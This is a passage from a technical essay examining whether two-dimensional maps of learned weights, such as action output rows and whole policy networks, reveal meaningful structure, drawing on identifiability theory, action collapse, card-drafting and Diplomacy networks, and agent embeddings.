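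Training narrows the range of scales, so a real network is unlikely to be as distorted as an adversary could make it. But even if weight decay leads to a unique scale, that scale may not be meaningful, because it can depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose a hidden unit of the cart responds only to a distance sensor, and an engineer switches the readings from metres to centimetres. The inputs become 100 times larger, so the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be 100 times smaller. If weight decay again makes the two lengths equal, each set of weights will be ten times smaller and the feature ten times larger. The policy is the same, but distances between actions' weights along this feature are a tenth of what they were.

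Many policy networks also share their hidden layers with a second output that estimates future reward, and the weights leading to that output count towards a unit's outgoing length. The scale of a feature then depends partly on how useful it is for predicting reward, which has no direct connection with choosing between actions.

One can partly correct for rescaling, using only the weights, by multiplying each column of the output matrix by the length of its hidden unit's incoming weights, including the bias. Rescaling the unit changes these two factors by inverse amounts, so their product stays the same. This works for a network with one hidden layer, but in a deeper network, rescaling a unit in an earlier layer changes the incoming lengths again. The method also depends on the units in which the sensors are measured, even more strongly than weight decay does.

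### What equal behaviour does determine

Research on identifiability concerns how much of a network's internal representation is determined by its outputs. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the central result for networks that multiply features by output vectors and apply softmax. If two such networks give the same probabilities for every input, then under certain conditions a single invertible matrix converts one network's features into the other's. The same holds for their output vectors.

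Their proof begins with the log-ratio. If the probabilities agree, the log-ratios agree too, so for every pair of actions

(w'_a − w'_b) · h'(s) = (w_a − w_b) · h(s)

where the primes mark the second network. With M features, one collects M such equations whose difference vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Stacked together, the difference vectors form invertible matrices, and solving the equations gives h' = A h for a fixed matrix A. The differences between output vectors then have to transform by the inverse transpose of A, so that the two changes cancel in the dot product.

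A linear map can stretch and shear, so it doesn't preserve distances or angles, but it does preserve straight lines and proportions along them. In the warehouse network, the vector for steering hard left is exactly 0.8 times the vector for steering left plus 0.2 times the vector for braking, so it lies a fifth of the way along the line from steering left to braking. The behaviour shows why every linearly equivalent network has the same arrangement. Leaving biases aside, the logit for steering hard left is always 0.8 times the logit for steering left plus 0.2 times the logit for braking.

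*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general form of this connection for language models. If the difference between one pair of output vectors is parallel to the difference between another pair, the two log-ratios are proportional for every input, and the reverse is also true. Only the part of each difference that affects the dot products has to be parallel. Such relationships describe behaviour in a way that distances do not. PCA preserves them because a linear projection keeps points on a line in line and parallel differences parallel. t-SNE instead preserves near neighbours, which a linear map can change.

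Roeder and colleagues' theorem requires as many independent difference vectors as there are features, so a network with M features needs at least M + 1 actions. Most policy networks don't meet this condition. Language models usually have enough words, but an Atari network with 512 features would need 513 actions and has at most 18. Marconato and colleagues removed the condition, but their version determines only the parts of the features and output vectors that affect the dot product, again up to a linear map. With 18 actions, those parts have at most 17 dimensions, so the features can be distorted in the remaining 495 without changing the policy.

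A t-SNE map of 18 actions therefore shows very little about behaviour. An invertible linear transformation can carry any 17 independent vectors, such as the differences between one action's weights and the other 17, onto any other 17 independent vectors. So policies that behave identically can have any arrangement of distances between their actions' weights, provided that the earlier layers are flexible enough to supply the matching features and the weights don't satisfy some exact relationship, like the one between the cart's left turns and brake. An ordinary ReLU layer of fixed size allows far fewer exact changes, but that restriction comes from the architecture, not the behaviour.

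Choosing a measure that no linear map can affect does not solve the problem when there are fewer actions than features. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses one such measure for language models, a "causal inner product" that needs only the weights and adjusts for the covariance of the output vectors. In effect, it rescales the space until the cloud of vectors is equally wide in every direction, a step called whitening. But 18 independent rows of weights, one per action, span 17 dimensions after centring, and whitening always places them all at the same distance from one another, whatever the network has learned. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a related warning that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular.

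Two separately trained policies never have exactly the same probabilities, and similar probabilities constrain the weights even less than identical ones would. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of models with different arrangements of output vectors, then lengthened those vectors. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation between their features, after the best linear adjustment, stayed near zero. This is possible because the models become very confident, and rearranging outputs that have almost no probability barely changes the divergence.

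In a less artificial example from the same paper, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with only two features on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the features of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, and in another they lay between those of automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18. Trucks and automobiles were neighbours in every run, so some relationships survived retraining. But the two models' predictions were not especially close (the divergence was about 1.1), and two features leave little room for ten classes, so this experiment shows only that models can perform about equally well while placing different classes next to each other.

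A later paper by much the same group, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that if two models' logits are close on average, which is a stronger condition than having close probabilities, then their features and output vectors must be nearly related by a linear map. In the experiments, "student" models learned to imitate a "teacher" by matching either its probabilities or its logits. On a small artificial data set, all the students were 99.9% accurate, but their features' correlation with the teacher's was 0.58 for students that matched probabilities and 0.999 for those that matched logits.

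For policies, these results make neglected actions look even less reliable. Training hardly moves their vectors, and the policy's probabilities hardly constrain them.

Identifiability research on reinforcement learning has focused on states. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a method for learning many skills can recover the true state features up to a linear map if the skills are diverse enough. Its theorem does not cover the output vectors of actions.

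### When training spaces the actions evenly

Research on neural collapse describes what training tends to produce, at least in classifiers. Late in training, the features of all the examples in a class converge towards a single point, and the classes' output vectors become equally long and equally far apart. For K classes, the cosine between any two centred vectors is then −1/(K − 1), which is −0.33 for four classes and −0.06 for 18.

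An action map of such a network would be useless for judging which actions are similar. Steering left would be as far from steering hard left as from braking, and any clusters would come from small irregularities or from the projection.

Zhou and colleagues looked for this pattern in policy networks. They built a grid world with four directions of movement, in which the agent visited all the states equally often and each action was the best choice equally often. They trained the network with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. The action vectors became equally long and evenly spaced, and the same happened in a car-racing game with discrete controls. They call this "action collapse".

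The distances between action weights did not become equal in Breakout or Pong. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to incomplete exploration and the unequal use of actions, which seems plausible, although four environments cannot separate these causes from other differences between the games. The result is mildly encouraging for t-SNE maps, because uneven distances survive in the more realistic cases. But if their explanation is right, some of that unevenness reflects how often the policy saw and used each action rather than which actions are related.

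Their second experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that good policies need meaningful distances. They fixed the output layer at perfectly even spacing before training and let only the earlier layers learn. With PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and a convolutional network, the final score rose from 19.8 to 20.9 in Pong and from 14,801 to 15,779 in Qbert. With another algorithm, TRPO, the Qbert score fell from 13,184 to 12,589. Overall, these networks played about as well as ordinary ones, even though their output rows contain no information about which actions resemble each other. Anything such a network learns about related actions must be in the features, which can raise the logits of two actions in the same states even if their rows are far apart.

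Even spacing is not the only possible outcome. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) cites a proof that the average features of ordered categories line up in order when a model learns them with a loss that takes the order into account. If a robot were trained this way on steering angles from hard left to hard right, a map of them would probably show that sequence. An ordinary softmax policy receives no information about the order of its actions, so a sequence on its map would have to come from the rewards and the states in which the agent earned them.

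## What has been seen when learned action vectors are projected?

When researchers project learned action vectors, they usually find groups that make sense to a person, such as moves with the same effect, units that players build together or cards of the same colour. In the clearest examples, the vectors come from models of the environment, records of human play or a network that imitates human choices, not from the output layer of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The maps are therefore only indirect evidence about policy weights.

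### Actions with the same effect

A map is easiest to judge when the right answer is available in advance. In *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Chandak and colleagues used a maze with 2^12, or 4,096, actions and compared the learned vectors with the displacements that the actions cause. (Large action sets also occur outside mazes. A recommendation system may have to choose among thousands of films, as Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, point out.)

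Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer with Action Embeddings for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe Chandak's method as modelling the inverse dynamics of the environment, which means inferring an action from the states before and after it. Their own method trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and an action's vector. Training adjusts the model and the vectors together to reduce prediction error, so two actions with the same effect can share a vector without increasing that error.

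Chen and colleagues tried this on an 11 × 11 grid where each action is a sequence of three steps. There are 4³ = 64 sequences, but many have the same result. Up-up-down and left-up-right, for example, both move the agent one square up. Counting the possible results gives 16 groups:

| Result of the three steps | Number of such results | Sequences leading to each |
|---|---|---|
| One square up, down, left or right | 4 | 9 |
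| Two squares in one direction and one to the side | 8 | 3 |
| Three squares in a straight line | 4 | 1 |

Four-dimensional vectors learned from 10,000 random transitions formed 16 separate groups when projected with PCA, and the groups were arranged almost as symmetrically as the grid itself. Adding the vectors for up-up-left and up-left-right, then subtracting the vector for left-right-left, gave a result close to the vector for up-up-up. This is strong evidence because the rules of the grid determine the correct groups before anyone draws the map.

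But these vectors describe the environment and were learned without reward. Training may lead a policy network to give similar scores to actions with the same effect, though one may still end up with a higher score, as with the cart's two left turns. The network may also give similar scores to actions with different effects. For example, "up" and "left" are equally good if the goal is up and to the left.

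Meaningful vectors didn't make learning faster by themselves. In Chen and colleagues' full method, the policy outputs a point and the agent takes the action with the nearest vector. On the grid tasks, the agent learned more slowly with this method than with the same learning algorithm without action vectors, unless it could reuse what it had learned on an earlier task.

The researchers also applied the method to a commercial online game, where they learned six-dimensional vectors for one character's skills from 50,000 transitions. On the PCA map, the skills that stun or silence an enemy stood apart, and the skills that cause damage lay closer together. This result is less convincing than the grid result. There are only about 15 skills, and some have several effects (one causes damage and also silences the enemy). Nothing determines how many groups there should be, so a reader could probably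 justify several other groupings.

### Actions that appear together

Act2Vec, the method in *The Natural Language of Actions*, learns vectors from the order of actions, without using their effects or rewards. It learned vectors for 12 types of drawing stroke from 70,000 squares drawn by people. In the projection, each of the four main directions had its own region, corner strokes lay near the directions they belong to, and clockwise and anticlockwise drawing formed mirror images. It learned a second set of vectors from only 3,000 actions by a person navigating a simple maze-like world. PCA arranged short sequences of these actions by forward movement and turning direction.

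The largest example used more than a million replays of the strategy game StarCraft II. The game has over 500 types of action, enough to make t-SNE a reasonable choice. On the map, the actions formed a cluster for each of the game's three races, with the actions that all races share in the middle.

The race clusters were almost inevitable because a player controls one race per game, so actions from different races don't occur in the same player's sequence. A separate map for the Terran race is more informative. It has regions for constructing buildings, training units and researching upgrades, and one small cluster contains the commands for training Marines, Marauders, Medivacs and Widow Mines. Players often combine these units, but the units do different jobs. Medivacs, for instance, transport and heal the soldiers.

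So neighbours on this kind of map can be actions that complement each other, and a policy need not give them similar scores in the same state. For example, a player may need a Medivac at a quite different point in the game from the first Marine.

*The Natural Language of Actions* also gives a mathematical argument that actions with similar contexts are interchangeable. Suppose that two actions have almost the same statistical association with each possible next state, with a difference below ε. If a policy then divides its probability equally between them, its expected total reward changes by at most

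6γε / (1 − γ)⁴

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common value, the bound is 594 million times ε. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and the bound rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.00000017. It also concerns associations with next states, whereas the maps use associations with neighbouring actions.

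The experiments provide better support. In a navigation task, a Q-network that computed its values from Act2Vec vectors collected more reward than one that learned a separate row of output weights for each action. The vectors evidently contain useful information, but this doesn't mean an ordinary network would learn the same arrangement in its output rows.

In *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) treated each chess move as a word and used GloVe, a word-embedding method from 2014, to learn 50-dimensional vectors from the games of human experts. They looked up the seven nearest neighbours of three chosen moves. One was exd8=Q, in which a pawn captures a piece on d8 and becomes a queen. All seven of its neighbours were captures, and five were also promotions. GloVe treats the name of a move as a single symbol, so these similarities must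 have come from the games.

The other two neighbours were rook captures on d8, probably the opponent's replies that remove the new queen. If so, the moves are neighbours because one follows the other, although no player ever chooses between them. That would be no reason to expect their output rows to be close in a chess policy.

Kim and Sandholm's PCA plots are weak evidence because they show only three chosen moves and their nearest neighbours. Since the neighbours were selected for being close to those moves in the full space, the points would probably form three groups on the plot even if the vectors were random.

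They made the same plots with general text-embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which process the characters in a move's name. The neighbours of Bxb5, a bishop's capture on b5, included Bxb6, a capture on a different square with a nearly identical name. A plot can therefore look well organised because it groups moves by their names rather than by their role in play.

Kim and Sandholm wanted to shrink large games by treating similar actions as one, and their study's best test used the vectors for this task, without a map. For a simple poker game with 256 cards, they learned vectors from a billion simulated hands, grouped the card deals by their vectors, solved the smaller game and measured how much a perfect opponent could gain against the solution. The groups generally worked better than random groups, so the vectors clearly captured something that matters for play, but they didn't work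 as well as a standard poker method that sorts hands by strength. However, the "actions" were card deals, which are chance events rather than a policy's choices.

### A card-drafting network that recovered colour

The most instructive map shows cards from the game *Magic: The Gathering*. In a draft, eight players each open a pack of 15 cards, keep one card and pass the rest on. They repeat this until the cards run out, then do the same with two more packs each, so each player ends up with 45 cards to build a deck from. Most cards have a colour, and most decks use only two colours, so a player who already holds several red cards has a good reason to take another.

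Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2021), in *Predicting Human Card Selection in Magic*, trained a network on 107,949 drafts from an online simulator to predict which card a person would take. This is similar to a policy network's task, with the cards the person already has as the state and the cards in the pack as the actions, but the network learned from human choices rather than from rewards.

It also has no softmax. It converts any set of cards into a vector of 256 numbers between −1 and 1. To make a choice, it computes one vector for all the cards in hand and one for each card on offer, and it selects the card whose vector is nearest to that of the hand. Each training example compares the card that a person took with one that the same person passed over:

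L = max(d(a,p) − d(a,n) + 1, 0)

Here d is Euclidean distance, a is the vector of the hand, p is the vector of the card taken and n is the vector of the other card. If the card taken is 0.8 from the hand and the other is 1.2 away, the loss is 0.6. Training then pulls the card taken closer to the hand and pushes the other away, until the other is at least 1 further away. On drafts held back for testing, the network chose the same card as the person 83.8% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best earlier method.

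The input identifies each card only by its position in a list of 265, with no names, rules or colours. Even so, when Bertram and colleagues projected the card vectors with t-SNE and coloured the points afterwards, cards of the same colour formed clear groups. Two-coloured cards mostly lay between the groups for their colours. The map also included a point for the empty hand, the state before the first pick. The colour groups extended from this point like the arms of a star, with cards strong on their own closer to the centre.

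The network could learn about colour only from the players' choices. Players with red cards tended to take more of them, so training repeatedly moved the red cards' vectors towards the same kinds of hand. This resembles how policy-gradient updates bring related output rows together, and it is the best evidence among these studies that a network can learn a category of actions from choices alone.

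Two differences make the card vectors better suited to t-SNE than output rows are. The first is that distance has a direct effect on the network's choices. By the triangle inequality, the distances from a hand to two cards can never differ by more than the distance between the cards:

|d(a,c₁) − d(a,c₂)| ≤ d(c₁,c₂)

Two cards that are 0.1 apart are therefore almost equally suitable for every possible hand. The corresponding guarantee for output rows includes a factor for the size of the hidden features, which can make the guarantee too loose to be useful. The second difference is that stretching one of the 256 coordinates changes the distances and usually some of the choices as well, so the rescaling that gave action A a new nearest neighbour is not available here. An ordinary policy network trained on the same drafts might learn just as much about colour and still produce a less orderly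 map.

The vectors are the network's outputs for single cards, which means they are also not weights in the narrow sense. But each card always produces the same output, so anyone with the trained network can calculate all 265 vectors without recording any drafts.

Some distances have less support from the data than others. A pack contains only one card from the two highest rarity levels, so the training data include no choices between two such cards. This may explain some odd results, such as the position of the rare card Goblin Trashmaster, which ranks third by distance from the empty hand but 51st and 112th in two expert rankings. Bertram and colleagues mention the lack of direct comparisons as one difficulty in ranking such cards.

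### What the correlation of 0.6243 measures

Bertram and colleagues warned against trusting every feature of the map. It showed two separate black clusters, which were more connected in other runs with the same settings. The researchers also applied k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the vectors in the original space, and it sometimes grouped together some white cards that seemed remote on the map. Changing the t-SNE settings altered the map even more.

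A few clusters also lay outside the star. The researchers suggest these might be weak cards, which people take late and only if the colour fits, but say the clusters could also be an artefact of the projection. A table of the original distances from the empty hand would help decide between these explanations.

The paper reports one numerical check of the map. It compares each card's distance from the empty hand on the two-dimensional map with its distance from the empty hand in the full embedding space. The Kendall correlation between the two lists of distances was 0.6243. The paper calls the embedding space 265-dimensional at this point but gives 256 dimensions elsewhere, and 265 is the number of cards.

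Kendall's correlation is 1 if two lists put every pair of cards in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. The 265 cards form 34,980 pairs. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.6243 means that the same card was closer to the empty hand in both the map and the full space for 81% of the pairs. The order was reversed for the other 19%, or about 6,600 pairs. Bertram and colleagues found that the disagreement came mainly from single points and clusters whose distances were very different in the two spaces.

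They conclude that the map gives a good intuition about the network's decisions. That seems fair for the first pick, when the network ranks cards by exactly these distances. But the result doesn't confirm the colour groups, because it leaves out the distances between cards. With the empty hand included, the map has 266 points and 35,245 distances between them, and the check covers 265 of those distances, or less than 1%. If every card were moved to a random position around the empty hand, at the same distance from it as before, the correlation would still be exactly 0.6243, but the colour groups would be gone.

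The colour groups are probably real, because t-SNE was not given the colours and 265 cards are very unlikely to group by colour by chance. But the map is weak evidence about how many groups there are, how far apart they lie or which cards are outliers.

The paper reports another Kendall correlation, 0.74, which relates a card's distance from the empty hand in the network's embedding to how often people took that card when it was available as a first pick. Cards that people took more often were closer. This result supports the network but isn't a second check of the t-SNE map, as readers could easily assume, because it doesn't use t-SNE distances. It isn't very surprising, since training moved the cards that people chose first towards the empty hand.

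In the same paper, Bertram and colleagues also trained a version of the network whose vectors had only two numbers each, which can be plotted without projection. It predicted 53.7% of the choices, compared with 83.8% for the version with 256 numbers. Accuracy rose strongly up to about 32 dimensions and stopped improving at about 128. Any two-dimensional map of these cards is therefore likely to lose much of what the network uses to choose between them, even if the colour groups survive.

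### Cards that the network had never seen

The original network works only for the 265 cards in its list. *Learning With Generalised Card Representations for "Magic: The Gathering"* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2024) replaced the list with descriptions of the cards, so that the network could also handle new ones. Each description combined the card's properties, its rules text, a compressed version of its picture, and statistics about how people use it. The vectors now had 512 dimensions.

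The researchers trained this network on 13 card sets with 2,990 different cards and held out a fourteenth set. It correctly predicted 55.4% of the choices in the held-out set, compared with about 22% for random guessing. They made a separate t-SNE map for each set. Cards of the same colour again formed groups, with multicoloured cards in between, and the map of the held-out set looked much like the others. In every map, five cards lay far from the rest. They come with every set, and players should never pick them.

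The colour groups here mean something different from those in the 2021 result. The first network had to infer colour from the players' choices, whereas the second could find it in the input, because colour is easy to recognise from the pictures alone. For the unseen cards, colour could only have come from the input, because the network had no choices to learn from. The map suggests that the network uses its input consistently across sets, and the prediction accuracy is stronger evidence of this. The paper has no counterpart to the 0.6243 check.

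An earlier experiment in the paper shows how the two sources of structure could be separated. Bertram and colleagues trained several networks on a single card set and changed only the input:

| Description of each card | Accuracy on the training set's cards | Accuracy on other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Position in a list | 67.8% | not possible |
| Random numbers | 67.9% | 23.8% |
| Compressed picture | 68.1% | 31.1% |
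| Properties, text, picture and statistics | 68.0% | 42.9% |

On drafts that the researchers held back from training, a network given random numbers in place of card descriptions was as accurate for familiar cards as one given full descriptions. A map of the random-number network would be more revealing. Random numbers contain no information about colour, so any colour groups among its vectors would have to come from the players' choices.

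### Policies with thousands of actions

None of the maps of grid moves, game skills, StarCraft commands, chess moves and cards plot the output rows of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. There is little direct evidence about such rows. Zhou and colleagues' work on action collapse is more relevant because they measured the distances between the rows themselves, but their environments have few actions.

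A better candidate for a t-SNE map is a policy for the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then carry them out simultaneously. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) built a network for the version without negotiation. They trained it first to imitate human games, then improved it through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning. The network handles one unit at a time, and its last layer computes a score for each of 18,584 possible orders. Each order has a row of 256 weights, with no biases to complicate the comparison.

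Unlike Atari policies, this network has more than enough points for t-SNE and far more actions than features, as Roeder and colleagues' theorem requires. Even if the theorem's other conditions hold, PCA would be safer than t-SNE for reading relationships between orders.

Under the game's rules, an order for a unit in Paris is never an alternative to an order for a unit in Moscow. If the network chooses only among a unit's legal orders, adding the same vector to all the Paris rows would not change the choice among them. The distance between Paris orders and Moscow orders would then have no meaning for that choice. Such offsets alone might produce a neat cluster for each province in a map of all 18,584 rows, so it would make more sense to centre and map the orders for one province at a time.

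The distances between provinces are not completely arbitrary, because the network also uses the rows as input. After it selects an order for one unit, it feeds that order's row back in so that its choice for the next unit can depend on that decision. Two rows may therefore be similar because the orders suit the same situations or because they have similar consequences for the other units, and a map cannot distinguish these causes.

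Rarely used orders may also form misleading clusters. Anthony and colleagues initialised these weights at random with a standard deviation of 1/√18,584, or about 0.007, so each row of 256 weights started with a length of roughly 0.1. Any cluster of rows still about that long after training probably consists of rarely used orders and should be ignored.

Language models are the largest case. The text so far is the state, the next token (a word or part of a word) is the action, and the output matrix has a row for each of tens of thousands of tokens. Press and Wolf's tests suggest that neighbourhoods in such a matrix can be meaningful. The whitening in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) is more useful here than for 18 Atari actions, because whitening doesn't force all the distances to be equal when there are more tokens than features.

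But token frequency can also produce clusters. Each training step on text pushes the vector of every incorrect next token away from the current features, by −π(a|s) h(s). Very rare tokens receive almost no other updates, so many of them are pushed in similar directions and may become neighbours even though their meanings are unrelated. Colouring a map of the output matrix by token frequency is therefore a useful check before looking for meaning in its clusters.

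The parallel with reinforcement learning is also incomplete. A language model normally learns its output matrix by predicting text, and developers apply reinforcement learning afterwards, if at all. The Diplomacy network similarly learned from human games first and from rewards later. In both cases, a cluster in the final weights may have formed before reinforcement learning began. To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, one would have to compare the rows from before and after that stage.

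## What appears when each point is a whole policy?

A t-SNE map can show thousands of policies, with each point representing all of one network's weights. Some published maps separate policies neatly by task, but the weights in those cases were generated by another network that was given information about the task, so the separation may only reflect that information. Separately trained policies are harder to compare because two networks that behave identically can have very different weights.

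### From a network to a point

To turn a network into a point, a program writes all its weights and biases into one long list, always in the same order. Programmers call this flattening. Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2019), in *Agent Embeddings*, flattened networks for Cart-Pole, a simulation in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Each network has one hidden layer of 30 units and 212 parameters in total:

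| Part of the network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Weights from 4 inputs to 30 hidden units | 120 |
| Biases of the hidden units | 30 |
| Weights from 30 hidden units to 2 actions | 60 |
| Biases of the actions | 2 |

With 100 such networks, the input to t-SNE is a table of 100 rows and 212 columns, and t-SNE processes the rows just as it does action vectors. All the networks need the same architecture so that the columns correspond. Bigger layers also have more influence on the distances between networks. Here, 150 of the 212 columns describe what the hidden units respond to, and only 62 describe how the network scores its actions.

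### Why identical policies can lie far apart

The columns correspond only by position. The first column always holds the weight from the first input to the first hidden unit, but hidden units have no natural order. In one training run, unit 1 may come to detect a goal on the left and unit 2 an obstacle, while in a run with different random starting weights it may be the other way round.

Take a smaller version of the warehouse cart, with two inputs (goal to the left, way blocked), two ReLU units, two actions and no biases. The table compares the network with a copy whose units have swapped places, and with a network that has no connection to the brake:

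| | Original | Units swapped | Brake disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into unit 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Weights into unit 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Action vector, steer left | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Action vector, brake | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Logits (left, brake) for input (2, 0.5) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Logits (left, brake) for input (0, 2) | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
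| Distance from the original | 0 | 3.74 | 2.00 |

Swapping the units leaves every logit unchanged but moves the network 3.74 from the original. The network without a working brake is closer to the original, at 2.00, although it brakes only 50% of the time when the way is blocked, compared with 98% for the original.

A layer of 30 units has 30! orderings, or about 2.7 × 10³², and they all produce the same behaviour. If u_i lists all the weights into and out of unit i, and n is the number of units, the average squared distance between a network and its reordered copies is

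2 × (Σ_i ‖u_i‖² − ‖Σ_i u_i‖² / n)

For the cart this gives 2 × (7 − 3.5) = 7, halfway between 0 for the original order and 14 for the swap. In a large layer whose units have very different weights, the second term is small, so the average squared distance is nearly twice the network's squared length. Two unrelated networks of that length are typically about that far apart.

Clusters can still appear on such a map because networks that start from the same random weights, or checkpoints saved during a single run, tend to keep their units in the same order and stay close together. A cluster may therefore reflect a shared origin rather than shared behaviour.

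Maps of single actions avoid this problem because swapping two units swaps the same two columns of the output matrix for every action. Rescaling ReLU units, however, distorts both kinds of map.

### Lining up the networks

The simplest remedy is to start every training run from the same random weights. A given unit then starts with the same weights in every network, and it will probably end up with a similar function if training doesn't move the weights too far. This isn't guaranteed after long training, and it doesn't help with networks that other people have already trained.

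One can also match the units afterwards. Chang and colleagues collected 10,000 varied Cart-Pole states and measured how strongly each hidden unit's activations in one network correlated with those of each unit in another. They paired the two most correlated units, set them aside and repeated this until every unit had a partner. They used the pairs to measure similarity, but one could also use them to reorder every network's weights to match a single reference network before making the map. This requires recorded states, so it loses the main convenience of working with weights.

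A more ambitious remedy is to train an encoder, a network that converts a policy's weights into a few numbers. Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, paired an encoder with a decoder that turns those numbers back into weights. They trained the pair to reproduce the policy's actions rather than its original weights, by minimising

(1/NM) Σ_i Σ_j ‖π_i(s_j) − π̂_i(s_j)‖²

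where π_i(s_j) is the action of policy i in state s_j, π̂_i is the reconstructed policy, and the sums cover N policies and M states. The decoder is free to return the hidden units in any order. If the encoder's output has only two numbers, it is already a map and needs no t-SNE.

Tenedini and colleagues say that this arranges policies purely by what they do. The loss encourages this but doesn't require it, because two reordered copies of a network could receive different codes that both decode to the right behaviour. Giving the copies different codes is wasteful when the code is small, which probably brings them together in practice.

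In *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, much the same group (Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues, 2026) later identified a weakness in comparing actions. Small differences accumulate, so policies that act almost identically at each step can end up in very different states. The theoretical guarantee for the earlier method multiplies the largest difference at any step by the number of steps. Over 1,000 steps, a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.01 per step gives a bound of 10, which rules out very little.

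The new loss compares the states that policies visit across the whole collection at once. This suits the aim of covering many behaviours, but it is a drawback for a map because two policies could swap places without raising the loss.

### Embeddings of pole-balancing networks

Chang and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of policies as points, although they did not draw a two-dimensional map. They spent more than a week training 74,000 Cart-Pole networks with different random seeds, settings and training times. They call these policy-gradient networks but describe them as Q-networks.

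They then trained a variational autoencoder on the flattened weights. Its encoder compresses a network's weights x into an "agent embedding" z of 32 numbers (64 beside one formula in the paper), and its decoder turns z back into weights. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the weights. The second keeps the embeddings close to a standard normal distribution, so that a randomly drawn z can be decoded into a new network. Because the first term compares weights rather than actions, the model treats reordered copies of a network as different.

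Chang and colleagues trained one version of the model on all the networks and one on each of four performance groups, then generated 200 new networks from each version. The table shows how many steps the networks kept the pole up, out of a maximum of 200:

| Training networks | Average survival in training set | Average survival of generated networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 steps | 21.8 | 11.0 |
| 51–100 steps | 69.7 | 77.3 |
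| 101–150 steps | 132.6 | 127.0 |
| 151–200 steps | 184.9 | 116.4 |
| All 74,000 | 106.7 | 136.7 |

A policy that acts at random lasts 22 steps on average, so most of the generated networks clearly work. But the model trained on the best networks generated worse ones than the model trained on the next-best group. Chang and colleagues suspect that a distribution with a single peak fits the best group badly. Reordered units could contribute by scattering similar policies across many separate regions.

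The researchers also moved in a straight line from one embedding to another:

z(α) = (1 − α)z₁ + αz₂

They decoded 20 points between α = 0 (the first agent) and α = 1.5 (past the second agent by half the distance between the two). Chang's 2018 blog post *Agent Embeddings*, which shares the paper's title, describes three patterns in the results. In a "slope", performance improves steadily from the worse agent to the better one, and often a little beyond it. In a "valley", the agents in between do much worse than either endpoint. One such agent swerved in the opposite direction from both and quickly let the pole fall. In a "hill", the agents in between do better than either endpoint. One example, between an agent that leaned left and one that leaned right, kept the pole up by favouring neither side.

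The paper's abstract mentions only the slope, and neither account reports how often each pattern occurred. Chang considers all three signs of a meaningful space. The hill and the slope make intuitive sense, but the valley is a reason for caution when reading a map of policies, because a point between two good policies may be a bad one.

The warehouse cart shows how reordering units can create a valley. Averaging the weights of the original network and its swapped copy gives a network with two identical units. When the goal is to the left, the original and the copy both brake 27% of the time, but the averaged network brakes 78% of the time. The autoencoder may not follow the straight path between the two sets of weights, so reordering is only a possible explanation for the Cart-Pole valleys.

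The paper also reports that good agents share similar hidden features but make different decisions, while bad agents do the reverse, but the measured difference in feature similarity is too small to support a general claim about good policies. Chang and colleagues compared ten good and ten bad networks, all generated by the model rather than trained on the task. They measured how much correlation is lost when each hidden unit may have only one partner, so a lower number means a closer match. The average was 2.75 for pairs of good networks and 3.13 for pairs of bad ones, with standard deviations of 1.96 and 1.7.

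It is also unclear how much the autoencoder learned beyond the networks in its training set. It generated similar networks when its encoder and decoder had only linear layers, which would make it closely related to PCA. In a test of repairing damaged networks, it recovered one network's performance even after the researchers had erased all its weights, and they suggest it may have memorised that network. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that four newer methods of generating network weights mostly produced copies of their training networks or simple blends of them.

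The approach also failed on larger networks. Chang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 10,000 image classifiers with 21,840 weights each, all more than 95% accurate. None of the classifiers it generated exceeded 30% accuracy.

### Weights generated for a task

t-SNE maps of whole sets of weights look much tidier when a single network generates all the weights. Such a network is called a hypernetwork. It writes every set of weights through the same output layer, so reordered units are much less of a problem.

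*Hyper-Decision Transformer for Efficient Online Policy Adaptation* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses a hypernetwork to adapt a robot-arm policy to new tasks. The policy's 13 million parameters stay fixed, and small added layers, called adapters, contain about 69,000 more. For each task, the hypernetwork takes the states and rewards from a successful demonstration and produces starting values for the adapters.

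For their map, Xu and colleagues gave the hypernetwork 100 demonstrations of each task and collected 100 sets of adapter parameters. They reduced the 69,000 dimensions to 1,000 with PCA, then to two with t-SNE at a perplexity of 10. The 45 training tasks and five test tasks were distinguishable from one another on the map. Xu and colleagues conclude that the hypernetwork extracts information specific to each task.

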